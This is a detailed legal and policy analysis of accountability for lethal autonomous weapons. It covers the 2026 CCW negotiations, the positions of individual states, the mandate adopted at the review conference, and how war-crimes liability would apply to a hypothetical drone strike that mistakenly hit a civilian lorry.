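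By this stage the verbs had fairly settled meanings. The American delegate explained that the drafters had been using "must" only for current legal obligations. "Should" marks a recommendation. Several delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like treaty language.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Draft of 3 September 2026 | In dispute that afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | States, parties and individuals "remain" responsible and accountable | They "remain" responsible; "accountable" removed | Whether to restore "accountable" |
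| Individual accountability | Must | No change announced | Nothing |
| Guidance and training | Should | Should, "inter alia" | "Are encouraged to" |
| Preventing and suppressing violations | Must take "all appropriate steps" | Must take "measures necessary" | Whose obligations, and where |
| Internal mechanisms | Must, for investigation, reporting and action | Must, without naming those tasks | "Need to" or "are encouraged to" |

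The argument about the wording of the opening paragraph was partly substantive. In the chair's new draft, humans were "responsible" for their decisions, but it was "accountability" that could not be transferred to machines, much as in the 2019 principle. Russia objected to the mismatch and wanted both terms in both halves, according to the UN (2026) transcript of that afternoon. The United States asked for time. Its delegate pointed out that people disagreed about whether "accountable" is a synonym for "responsible" or refers more narrowly to holding violators to account. Adding the word would change nothing if it is a synonym, but on the narrower meaning, "at all times accountable" could be read as a promise that somebody will conduct an inquiry. The chair set the question aside.

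Under the same draft, as the chair read it out, people were responsible for decisions about the *use* of LAWS. The December version had covered decisions "with regard to LAWS". An official who buys a drone after seeing poor test results has made a decision with regard to it, but it is debatable whether that is a decision about its use.

According to the UN (2026) transcript for 2 September, Pakistan's delegate supported the sentence on the life cycle on the grounds that it makes states answerable for the consequences of their decisions as well as the decisions themselves. The wording hardly supports that reading. In the lorry case, there was a decision to launch the drones and, months earlier, a decision to test them in summer, but nobody decided to hit the lorry. To connect those decisions to the nine deaths, a lawyer would have to use rules on causation and fault that the draft does not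 contain.

The paragraph on individual accountability refers to a chain of *human* command and control, and delegates accepted it without comment. A speaker from the University of Nottingham noticed that the paragraph on control measures now referred only to a "responsible chain of command and control". Stop Killer Robots had said in March that such chains "will and must always be human". On that view, omitting "human" changes nothing, but a later reader could reasonably ask why the drafters included the word in one paragraph and not the other.

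### Whose violations?

In December, the duty to prevent and suppress violations covered violations of international law generally. By 3 September, the revised duty covered violations of "international law applicable in armed conflict" relating to the use of LAWS under a state's jurisdiction. According to the UN (2026) transcript of that morning, the chair said the change was meant to reflect the varying obligations of different states.

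Three governments then proposed narrowing it further. The United States wanted states to suppress only violations of their own obligations, because someone on American soil might breach a rule that binds another country but not the United States, and American courts would probably have no jurisdiction. Türkiye wanted to replace "jurisdiction", which it considers contested, with a state's own territory. South Korea suggested referring only to "their use" of LAWS.

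If the army in the lorry case were fighting abroad, Türkiye's wording would not cover the strike. South Korea's would, since the drones belonged to the state, but it would not cover an armed group or private contractor using autonomous weapons inside the country. The older formula, "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction", was meant to cover both cases. The Geneva Conventions would still oblige the state to deal with grave breaches whichever version was adopted, so in practice the gap would mainly affect less serious violations.

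### The missing investigation

The chair cut the paragraph on internal mechanisms more heavily than any other. On 2 September he had proposed only a small change, clarifying that each state would look into its own use of LAWS and not other countries'. Russia wanted the paragraph deleted. Its delegate called it an attempt to interfere in the internal affairs of states and compared the word "must" to a dictate. Pakistan replied that "internal" was the operative word, since the paragraph prescribed no forum, procedure or institution. It added that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations.

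The next morning the chair presented a version that kept, in his words, "only the essence that is needed". It omitted the words "investigation", "reporting" and "appropriate action". The draft would still have required a state to ensure effective internal mechanisms, but it no longer specified what they were for. Britain observed that the sentence now seemed to lack an object, and suggested mechanisms for *addressing* incidents.

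The United States objected even to that sentence. It did not believe the sentence reflected a current legal obligation and proposed replacing "must" with "need to". Britain and South Korea agreed. Panama asked to keep "must", and Russia preferred "are encouraged to". The chair was about to propose "need to" to the room when he saw the Russian delegate signalling no, and he moved on.

Pakistan and the United States were probably both right, because they were talking about different duties. States have a well-established duty to investigate alleged war crimes, but existing law less clearly requires them to maintain mechanisms for every incident that *may* involve *any* violation of IHL. Delegates could have written two sentences, with a "must" for alleged war crimes and a "should" for other incidents, but they had about a day left and many other disagreements to settle.

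### Design and records

Two provisions outside the accountability paragraphs had given some detail on what states should do during a weapon's life cycle. One required states to take the agreed prohibitions and measures into account in the design, development and use of LAWS. Russia called this sentence redundant. Brazil answered that the design phase is the most critical one for later compliance with the rules, and Pakistan's delegate said that if the sentence was redundant, keeping it would do very little harm. South Korea suggested replacing it with a passage that delegates had agreed in 2019, on considering risks such as civilian casualties and loss of control during design, development, testing and deployment. Russia had also been promoting that passage, but wanted it placed elsewhere.

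The other provision concerned traceability, which the Nottingham speaker defined as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The July draft required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC had urged states to keep all four requirements. Pakistan's delegate argued that individual accountability and effective investigation cannot be established after the event unless the designers have built traceability and explainability into the weapon. Israel found it unclear what standard "traceable" would set or how it related to IHL, and supported an American proposal to delete the subparagraph. Russia wanted the terms defined before it would agree to any of them.

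Explainability was the first of the four to be dropped, in the draft of 3 September. Human Rights Watch says the adopted report contains none of them, no longer refers to design and development, and covers only IHL rather than international law as a whole. The narrower scope also affects responsibility, because human rights law continues to apply during armed conflict and has its own demanding rules on investigating deaths. An instrument confined to IHL would leave those rules to operate separately.

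The word "must" remained in several places in the report. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye listed six paragraphs that used it and stated for the record that it understood them to reflect each state's existing obligations and create no new ones (UN transcript, 4 September).

### What the phrases leave open

At least four people made decisions that contributed to the deaths in the lorry case. A developer trained the drones to recognise launchers. A test officer accepted a 2% error rate measured in summer. A commander approved a winter mission, and an operator launched it. Under the December draft, all four remain responsible and accountable for their decisions, as does their state.

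The draft gives no method for dividing responsibility among the developer, the test officer, the commander and the operator. It does not settle whether a developer's mistake reduces the commander's responsibility, or whether the commander could rely on the test officer's approval. The chain of command helps to some extent because it connects the operator to the commander, but it probably does not include the developer, who may work for a company. It also may not include everyone who handles the weapon. The chair noted on 2 September that the personnel who exercise control over a system are not necessarily those in the broader chain of command.

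The draft also does not set a mental element. Suppose the commander did not know that snow might confuse the drones but could have found out by asking. Whether that is a crime, a disciplinary offence or no offence at all depends on the "applicable international law" the draft refers to and on the law of the commander's own country. The accountability paragraphs include no duty to compensate anyone. Even the fuller December version left each army to decide who would investigate, how soon and how independently, and whether the families would see the result.

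### Restating the law

There are reasonable grounds for the CCW texts to say so little about responsibility. The rules on state responsibility and war crimes already apply to every weapon. If each weapons treaty had its own rules on guilt, the standard would vary by weapon, and defendants would dispute at trial whether a particular drone met the definition of a LAWS. A list of responsible people would create a similar problem, because anyone missing from it could claim to be exempt.

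The parties also have different treaty obligations. Some have not joined Additional Protocol I, and some have not joined the International Criminal Court, so a group that works by consensus cannot easily agree on one mental element for all of them. A clumsy restatement of existing law may also do harm. The chair dropped the paragraph on manufacture partly because using "should" there risked weakening duties that states already have. Sweden likewise asked that the report not undermine existing law.

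According to Varella, the ICRC told the March session that restating the law is not enough, and that the text should also clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and add specific measures. Pakistan argued there that delegates should judge a safeguard by whether it meets the challenges of this century, not by whether its words already appear in IHL.

The CCW's history partly supports the view that a new instrument could address responsibility without rebuilding the law. The amended mines protocol obliges each party to take measures to ensure penal sanctions against people who, in an armed conflict and in breach of the protocol, *wilfully* kill or seriously injure civilians. States have therefore already included a punishment and a mental element in a CCW instrument, and under its mandate the GGE had to take the existing protocols into account. A similar clause on autonomous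 weapons would cover a commander who sent drones to kill villagers, but it would do little about a weapon that hit a lorry nobody had wilfully attacked.

The defence is strongest on the mental element and the division of responsibility, which general law covers in detail and where the CCW has no special competence. It is much weaker on what governments removed in September. A duty to record what a drone detected, or to investigate when it kills the wrong people, gives a court or an inquiry the facts it needs to apply the existing standard of guilt, without setting a new one.

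## Do states think existing law is enough?

Every government in the talks accepts that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. When delegates discuss whether that is enough, they often conflate whether armies need more detailed rules with whether any new document should be legally binding. A government can want more detailed rules and still refuse a treaty, which is roughly the American position.

Many delegations set out their views one morning in September 2026, when the preparatory committee for the review conference discussed the report the GGE had just adopted. Unless otherwise noted, the statements below come from the United Nations transcript of that meeting.

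### Russia, the United States and India

Russia's delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. Russia argues that IHL already covers weapons that use AI, that these weapons can make attacks less harmful, and that human control ensures that armies comply. But Russia would leave the "specific forms and methods" of control to each state. That makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, because outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether an army controlled its weapons adequately. The army in the lorry case could reply that a 10 km square and a 90-minute limit were its chosen form of control. Critics would have to rely on the general duty to take feasible precautions, and argue about what was feasible.

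In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be best, because states could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice change. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report on the conference from 日本時事新聞, summarises the paper. The United States also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly.

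Yet in September the American delegate had asked for "further elaboration of how existing IHL rules apply", and for more work on when a modified weapon needs a fresh legal review. A law can cover a case and still need explaining, so the request is consistent with the claim that existing law is enough, but it narrows that claim. On this view, existing law is enough once experts have worked out what it requires, and after three years of meetings the American delegation thought they still had more work to do.

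India usually sides with these two, though its September statement focused more on the pace of the talks than on whether existing law is adequate. India called the agreed elements a "carefully balanced foundation", wanted the group to have enough time to continue deliberating, and warned against stigmatising new technology or creating parallel sets of rules. It also wanted governments to discuss how they apply the elements at home. The United States proposed similar exchanges, on a voluntary basis. These could help accountability a little, because critics could compare a government's conduct with the practice it described, but a government with poor practice could choose not to describe it.

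### Türkiye's statement

Türkiye made the most careful legal case for this position on 4 September, a few hours before the GGE adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, its delegate argued that "must" creates no new duties.

Türkiye understands each "must" to apply to a state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. Its delegate expressly mentioned that Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. The delegate gave the example of the paragraph on legal reviews of weapons, which Türkiye said each state would conduct under its own obligations. The explicit treaty duty to review new weapons is in Article 36 of the Protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires the same of states outside it. Under Türkiye's reading, one could therefore conclude that the paragraph requires nothing of Türkiye.

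Türkiye's statement also dealt with customary law, which can bind states even without a treaty. Custom develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and a text that repeatedly uses "must" and that no government blocked is some evidence of that belief. Türkiye said it was joining consensus on a "technical reference" and that its acceptance was not an acknowledgement that the report's provisions "reflect settled rules of customary international law". If a lawyer later cited the report against Türkiye, it could point to this statement in reply.

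On human control, Türkiye denied that the report sets a new standard. It also said that one of the control measures does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. An army could interpret this very broadly. In the lorry case, the commander authorised an area, a period and a type of target, and the drone kept to the area and the period but, by mistake, not to the type of target.

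Türkiye said that the group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one. It also said that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. An investigator trying to learn why a drone mistook a lorry for a launcher might need both. A state can give this material to its own investigators without sharing it with foreign governments, but Türkiye did not make that distinction in its statement.

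### Austria, Brazil and the case for a treaty

Austria joined the same consensus but was unhappy for the opposite reason. Its delegate told the preparatory committee that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". Austria regretted the last-minute changes, which it blamed on a few unnamed delegations, and the removal of important paragraphs. It wanted the conference to start negotiating a protocol in November, arguing that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle the issues left open in the last week.

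Other delegations also saw gaps. Brazil and Ireland regretted the loss of predictability, reliability and traceability, and Ireland also regretted the absence of legal review for modified weapons. Norway wanted a human to authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets. Mexico wanted a stronger result on traceability and accountability, and firmer provisions on testing and bias.

Brazil complained, more seriously, that the report failed to recognise some existing duties of states, such as the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. A government could later use that omission to claim that states had declined to affirm the rule. Panama tried to prevent this by saying that nobody may interpret the elements in a way incompatible with existing law, including the duty to guarantee accountability for violations. Panama is right that a non-binding report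 can't repeal a rule.

Austria argued for a treaty mainly on the grounds of legal clarity. It feared that without common rules, "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" would undermine the law. This answers Russia directly, and I expect it to matter most in disputes over responsibility, because an accusation of unlawful conduct is easier to sustain when both sides accept the standard. But a binding text can also be vague, and "control and human judgement" would be no clearer in a protocol than it is in the report.

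Support for negotiating has grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Pakistan, a large, well-armed country, signed the joint working paper that the group submitted to the parties' meeting in November 2025 (CCW, 2025). A year after Brazil's statement, the number of countries was above 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

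Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts states by their attitude to a binding instrument, which is a different question from whether they think existing law is enough. The title also overstates their support, since some of the 98 are only open to negotiating an instrument.

### Governments in between

Many governments favour a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The approach concerns the content of the rules, so a state can support it without supporting a treaty. New Zealand wants both tiers in a binding instrument. Norway thinks negotiations should aim for a binding instrument as well as practical guidelines, and Switzerland is open to combining legally and politically binding parts. France said the next mandate could be a negotiating mandate, but offered to work towards whatever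 could win consensus. France also listed how to implement accountability in practice among the subjects experts still had to discuss.

Singapore raised a practical objection to moving fast towards a binding instrument. It called such an instrument the "gold standard" but said that one without the states most capable of developing and using these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". Japan likewise emphasised rules on which all 128 parties, including the major military powers, can reach consensus.

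China's position is harder to determine. In September its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies within the CCW and hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say which rules or whether they should be binding. China has supported a prohibition for years, but a working paper it submitted in 2022 describes the weapons to be banned by five characteristics, including that nobody can terminate the weapon once it starts and that it can learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon. If all five must be present, a drone with a working recall button would fall outside the ban. China can therefore support a prohibition without giving up much or taking a position on who is responsible for the weapons that are not banned.

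### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. By then, governments had put forward quite different plans for the GGE's next mandate. 日本時事新聞 compares them with the final decision:

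| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument, "without prejudging its nature" | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

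The American plan would have run for five years, ending with a report to the next review conference in 2031. The seven states wanted the negotiators to settle the remaining disagreements instead of discussing them again.

The adopted mandate combined one side's deadline with the other's meeting days but did not resolve the main dispute. Over two years, the group is to draft a document setting out the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The group must consider how existing IHL applies, what measures would help states implement it, and whether IHL needs codifying and developing. In its report, the group is then to recommend what legal form the document should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

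Under the new mandate, the group that has been unable to answer whether existing law is enough must therefore consider the question again. There is still some progress, since the previous mandate was for *elements* of an instrument and this one is for the instrument itself. The conference also endorsed the September elements, so delegates will have an agreed text to start from when they meet on 1 March 2027. But the new document is about IHL, and rules on reparation or companies' liability belong mostly to other branches of law. Governments that want such rules will probably have to present them as ways of implementing IHL.

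The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the talks, called the mandate a "significant step forward", while campaigners saw it as the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

The consensus rule largely explains the result. The United States or Russia could block a proposal for a protocol, while Austria or Brazil could block one for a non-binding text, so the parties adopted a sentence that neither side had to oppose. The rule also affected the rest of the conference. The parties could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure, dropped the preamble of the final declaration, and could not formally review how the convention was working. 日本時事新聞 notes that the final document doesn't identify who objected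 or why. The same rule will apply in 2028, when one government could again prevent the GGE from recommending a protocol.

### Voting in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by vote and includes all 193 UN members, while the CCW has 128 parties. On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a draft resolution calling on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. India and Türkiye did not vote against it, despite their reservations in Geneva.

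Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and this one asked the CCW to act rather than starting separate negotiations. Not all of the 163 states that supported it are ready to move the talks out of the CCW. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the subject to another forum, warning that competing forums could deepen the divisions. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

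The Assembly has already given the subject a second venue. Under its resolution 79/62 of 2024, states held informal consultations in New York, where the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, briefed them. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he welcomes "those of you who are new to the process". Governments outside the CCW could take part without first joining the treaty.

The General Assembly could go further and launch treaty negotiations by majority vote. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference, and the Assembly adopted the treaty a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and India abstained and have never joined. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines had also gone outside the CCW in the 1990s. They got a much stricter treaty than the CCW's mines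 protocol, but the United States, Russia, China and India have not joined it.

Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of the parties to have a conference convened to consider a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had likewise advised states in August that they could make a formal proposal under the convention if consensus on a mandate failed. This route would keep a single state from blocking the start of negotiations, but one could probably still block the result, because Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

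### What a treaty could add

Opponents of a treaty are right that the basic rules on responsibility already exist. A state that uses an autonomous drone to bomb a market on purpose has broken the law, and the officer who ordered it has committed a war crime. Nobody needs a protocol to say so. (Lawyers do dispute whether criminal law can reach people who did not intend the harm, and none of the proposals in November would have settled that.)

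The argument for guidance instead of a new treaty is weaker when the law lacks a duty than when an existing duty is unclear. If officers don't know how proportionality applies to a weapon that picks its target an hour after launch, good guidance can help them and can be ready sooner than a treaty. But guidance can't oblige an army to keep a drone's sensor records or to retest the drone after a software update. It can only recommend these steps. An inquiry may cite the recommendation as evidence of what a careful army does, but ignoring it would not by itself break the law.

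A treaty could also change when a breach occurs. The ICRC wants a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and told the preparatory committee that the proposal had found broad support before the group left it out. Suppose that rule had bound the army in the lorry case, and that nobody could say how the drones would behave in snow. The state would have been in breach once it launched them, whatever they went on to hit. Lawyers for the nine families would have to show that the army could not predict what its weapon would do, instead of showing that a particular precaution was feasible or that the expected harm was excessive. They would need the test results to do this. Punishing the commander would still require a corresponding criminal offence.

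Restating existing law in a report like the GGE's binds nobody and is at most evidence of what states believe the law to be, but restating it in a protocol creates a treaty obligation for every state that joins, including those that never accepted the original rule. For example, the CCW's amended mines protocol restates the rules on indiscriminate attacks, proportionality and precautions for mines and booby traps, and the United States, India and Türkiye all joined it while remaining outside Additional Protocol I. A protocol on autonomous weapons could do the same for weapons reviews, so that its parties would have to conduct them whether or not customary law already requires it.

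Singapore's objection counts against this. If the army in the lorry case belonged to a state that had not joined the protocol, the families would be no better off than they are now. Wide membership is possible, since 111 states had joined the protocol on blinding lasers by May 2026, including the United States, Russia and China. But those three could also have blocked that protocol's text if they disliked it. A treaty adopted by vote could contain stricter duties on records and testing, but the states whose armies have the most autonomous weapons would be the most likely to stay out of it.

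A consensus protocol has the reverse problem, because its drafters may have to weaken the duties to keep the states with those armies in. Türkiye's statement shows that a small qualification would be enough to do this. If each "must" applied only to the extent of a state's existing obligations, a government could ratify the protocol without taking on any new ones.

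## Can an individual be convicted of a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon?

A court can convict an officer under existing law for deliberately sending autonomous drones to kill civilians. The commander in the lorry case would be much harder to convict, because the commander meant to destroy rocket launchers and a drone hit a lorry by mistake. Bo noted in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that no one had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AWS or another AI targeting system. Most of the difficulty is in the mental element, which depends on the crime charged and the court.

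### Attacking civilians

McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, breaks down the Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians, using the Elements of Crimes, a document that guides judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in applying the statute. A prosecutor must prove that:

1. the accused directed an attack;
2. its object was a civilian population or individual civilians;
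3. the accused meant those civilians to be its object;
4. the attack was connected with an armed conflict;
5. the accused knew the facts that made it an armed conflict.

This crime does not require a death. In the lorry case, the link with an armed conflict is easy to prove, and the commander plainly directed an attack at rocket launchers. It is less clear that the commander also directed the strike on the lorry. Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who doubts whether a prohibited strike that results from an AI system's failure counts as the user's act at all.

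The prosecution would probably fail on the requirement that the accused meant to attack civilians. Article 30, the statute's general rule, requires intent and knowledge. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it, and they intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the judges who tried Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, interpreted that phrase as "virtual certainty". They also treated the choice to target civilians as part of the conduct, not as a consequence. On a strict reading, a commander who was virtually certain that civilians would die, but did not mean to attack them, would not be guilty of this particular crime.

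Lawyers disagree about that reading. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think the user need only have been practically certain that the attack would be directed against civilians. In her 2025 article, Bo describes crimes of this kind as requiring direct intent. On either view, the commander in the lorry case can plead mistake of fact, which is a defence under the statute if it negates the mental element.

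Judges can sometimes infer the intent to attack civilians from the choice of weapon. In May 1995 Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, had Orkan rockets fired at Zagreb, killing seven people. At that range the rockets could land about a kilometre off target, and they scattered bomblets. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected the defence that he was aiming at military targets and convicted him of attacking civilians. A drone that misidentifies 2% of lorries is far more discriminating than an Orkan, but if the drones could not tell lorries from launchers in snow, and the commander knew it, a court could draw the same inference.

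### Disproportionate attack

For the Rome Statute's crime of disproportionate attack, the Elements of Crimes require that the accused actually judged the expected civilian harm to be clearly excessive. The court assesses that judgement on the information the accused had at the time.

This charge looks better suited to a statistical risk, because it concerns the harm the commander expected rather than the target the commander wanted to hit. In the lorry case, however, the commander would expect 0.8 mistaken strikes, or one or two civilian deaths if lorries in the area usually carry two people. That helps the defence, since few judges would call that many deaths clearly excessive if the launchers were firing on a town. The commander had no reason to expect a lorry with nine people in it. It's also uncertain whether the crime fits the facts, because lawyers usually take incidental harm to mean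 harm to people near a lawful target, not to people the weapon mistook for one.

### Recklessness

People are reckless if they foresee a risk of harm and take it without justification. They are negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. Many European legal systems also recognise *dolus eventualis*, in which the accused foresees a harmful result and accepts it or is indifferent to it. The difference between this and recklessness is disputed, but both would cover some commanders who use a weapon they know to be unreliable.

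Additional Protocol I uses a different word from the Rome Statute. It is a grave breach of the Protocol to "wilfully" make civilians the object of attack, if this causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's 1987 commentary includes recklessness in "wilfully", describing a person who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". It excludes ordinary negligence. The Yugoslav tribunal took the same view, for example in its 2016 judgment against Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader.

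ICC judges were divided at first. In 2007 a pre-trial chamber accepted *dolus eventualis* in the case of Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader. In 2009 a different chamber rejected it in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In its 2014 judgments, the court settled on virtual certainty. McDougall regards recklessness as excluded. Bo and colleagues think this is still arguable, because the definition of the crime uses the word "intentionally", which may set a slightly different standard from Article 30.

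The same commander could therefore be guilty under one treaty and innocent under the other:

| The commander's state of mind | Rome Statute: attacking civilians | Protocol I: "wilfully" |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the drones to hit civilian lorries | Guilty | Guilty |
| Was virtually certain that they would | Disputed | Probably guilty |
| Knew that snow might confuse them and took an unjustified risk | Probably not guilty | Guilty, if recklessness is enough |
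| Should have thought about snow but did not | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Had good reason to think that winter made no difference | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Recklessness is less useful to a prosecutor in cases of disproportionate attacks. The Protocol requires only "excessive" rather than "clearly excessive" harm, but it too requires that the accused launched the attack *knowing* that the harm would be excessive.

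The Protocol has no court of its own, so its parties must prosecute grave breaches in their national courts, and national laws vary. Bo and colleagues report that some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently, while others treat negligence as a disciplinary or administrative matter. Soldiers who comply with IHL have immunity for acts of war, so they usually cannot be charged with ordinary murder. Fighters without that immunity can be. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, although it thought that those responsible had probably mistaken it for a military aircraft.

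### When does a probability become knowledge?

In the lorry case, the drones have a 0.98^40 (about 45%) chance of classifying all 40 lorries correctly, which leaves a 55% chance of at least one wrongful strike. A commander who did this calculation would know that a mistake was more likely than not, but far from virtually certain.

With 200 lorries, the chance that at least one will be hit is about 98%, and with 228 it reaches 99%. No court has said what percentage amounts to virtual certainty, but 98% must be close. But a commander who knows that some lorry will be hit has not necessarily meant to attack civilians. If an air force drops 1,000 guided bombs, each with a 1% chance of going astray, it can be virtually certain that at least one will, yet nobody thinks that this alone makes the campaign an attack on civilians. If it did, even careful generals would become guiltier the longer a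 war lasted.

The 98% figure matters more for crimes defined by their consequences. Wilful killing and murder, its equivalent in civil wars, require that the accused killed someone and was aware of the facts that gave the victim protection. Under Article 30, the accused need only be aware that death will occur in the ordinary course of events. McDougall thinks a court could well convict someone who used an AWS among many civilians knowing that it could not reliably identify who was taking part in the fighting. These charges also face a legal obstacle, because some lawyers think the crimes mainly protect people in the enemy's hands, not people killed by a long-range weapon.

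The disproportionality charge also gets slightly easier to prove with 200 lorries. The commander would expect four mistaken strikes and, with two people in each lorry, eight deaths. But the commander could be 98% sure that somebody would die without knowing that the number of deaths would be clearly excessive.

The result also depends on what counts as one attack. One mission with 200 lorries carries the same total risk as five with 40 each. An operator who launches one of the five foresees a 55% chance of a wrongful strike, while a general who approves all five foresees a 98% chance. Judging only single missions would let an army keep every officer below virtual certainty by dividing up the work, but judging only the total would raise the problem of the 1,000 bombs. It is more sensible to judge each officer by their own decision, which makes the general the more natural defendant.

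Under a recklessness standard, 55% is easily enough to show that the commander foresaw a risk. The question would then be whether the risk was justified, given the importance of the launchers and the alternatives. Using the drones looks prudent if human pilots would have misidentified 4% of the lorries, but much worse if the army could have had a person check each target with a minute's delay.

### Summer tests in winter

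If snow raised the error rate from 2% in the summer tests to 5%, the chance of at least one wrongful strike among 40 lorries would be 87%. At a 10% error rate, the chance would be over 98%. The commander may therefore have launched a mission that was almost certain to hit a civilian lorry, while believing that the odds were roughly even.

The commander's guilt depends on what the commander knew, not on the true winter error rate. Suppose the commander asked the test officer about snow, and the officer said it made no difference. That commander made an honest mistake, and Bo and colleagues accept that users may generally assume that people earlier in the process acted in good faith. A commander who never asked was at most negligent. A commander who was warned that snow might double the errors, and launched anyway without a pressing reason, was arguably reckless.

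Bo and colleagues suggest that legal reviews of weapons, and the manuals based on them, can establish what users knew. If the manual limits the drones to ground without snow, a prosecutor can use the commander's breach of that limit as evidence that the commander knew of the danger. The manual is less helpful if it doesn't mention snow because nobody tested the drones in it.

The 2% figure may be unreliable even in summer. If it came from one error in a test with 50 lorries, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. The chance of a wrongful strike among 40 lorries could then be anything from 2% to 99%, so a commander who knows only the 2% figure knows little about the mission's risk. The errors are also probably not independent, since all twelve drones run the same software. If one common make of lorry looks like a launcher under snow, the drones will tend to make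 the same mistake. For the same average error rate, this makes both a mission with no mistakes and a mission with many mistakes more likely.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility seems to avoid these problems because it has a lower mental element. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or "should have known", that the forces were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, punish them or refer them for investigation. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. The Yugoslav tribunal's standard was somewhat stricter for prosecutors, who had to show that the commander had information pointing to the crimes.

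But the doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a drone can't commit one, because it has no intent or knowledge. When it hits the lorry, there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) makes this point and adds that punishing a machine would be pointless. The commander also might not know what the weapon was about to attack, and might have no time or radio link to stop it. Treating an AWS as a subordinate would also contradict the GGE's 2019 guiding principles, which warn against anthropomorphising these weapons.

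Some writers want to extend command responsibility to cover machines. Peter Margulies, for example, would require "dynamic diligence" from commanders, including technical expertise, real-time monitoring, frequent reviews of the weapon's output, and limits on time, distance and expected civilian harm. McDougall is sceptical, arguing that a diligent commander would still escape liability if the weapon did something unpredictable, and that a commander who had done something seriously wrong could usually be prosecuted as a perpetrator without the extension.

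The second objection overlooks negligent commanders. A commander who should have asked about snow but did not is negligent, and negligence does not make anyone a perpetrator under Article 30. Margulies's extension could cover that commander. It would also create an odd difference between weapons, because the ICC could punish a negligent officer for a drone's errors but not for a howitzer's.

Command responsibility works normally when a human subordinate commits the crime. Suppose the operator deliberately gave the drones a target profile matching civilian lorries, and the commander found out and did nothing. The operator is guilty of attacking civilians, and the commander of failing to prevent or punish the crime.

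A commander can also be directly liable, most obviously for ordering an attack on civilians. McDougall gives another example, in which someone decides to keep using an AWS after it becomes apparent that a programming error makes it strike indiscriminately. In the lorry case, this would matter if the army sent the same drones out again the next day, still in snow, after seeing pictures of the burnt lorry. Human Rights Watch asks whether a mistake by one robot would put a commander on notice about others of the same model. It should if they run the same software in the same weather, because one drone's error is then much better evidence about the other eleven than one soldier's crime is about the rest of the platoon.

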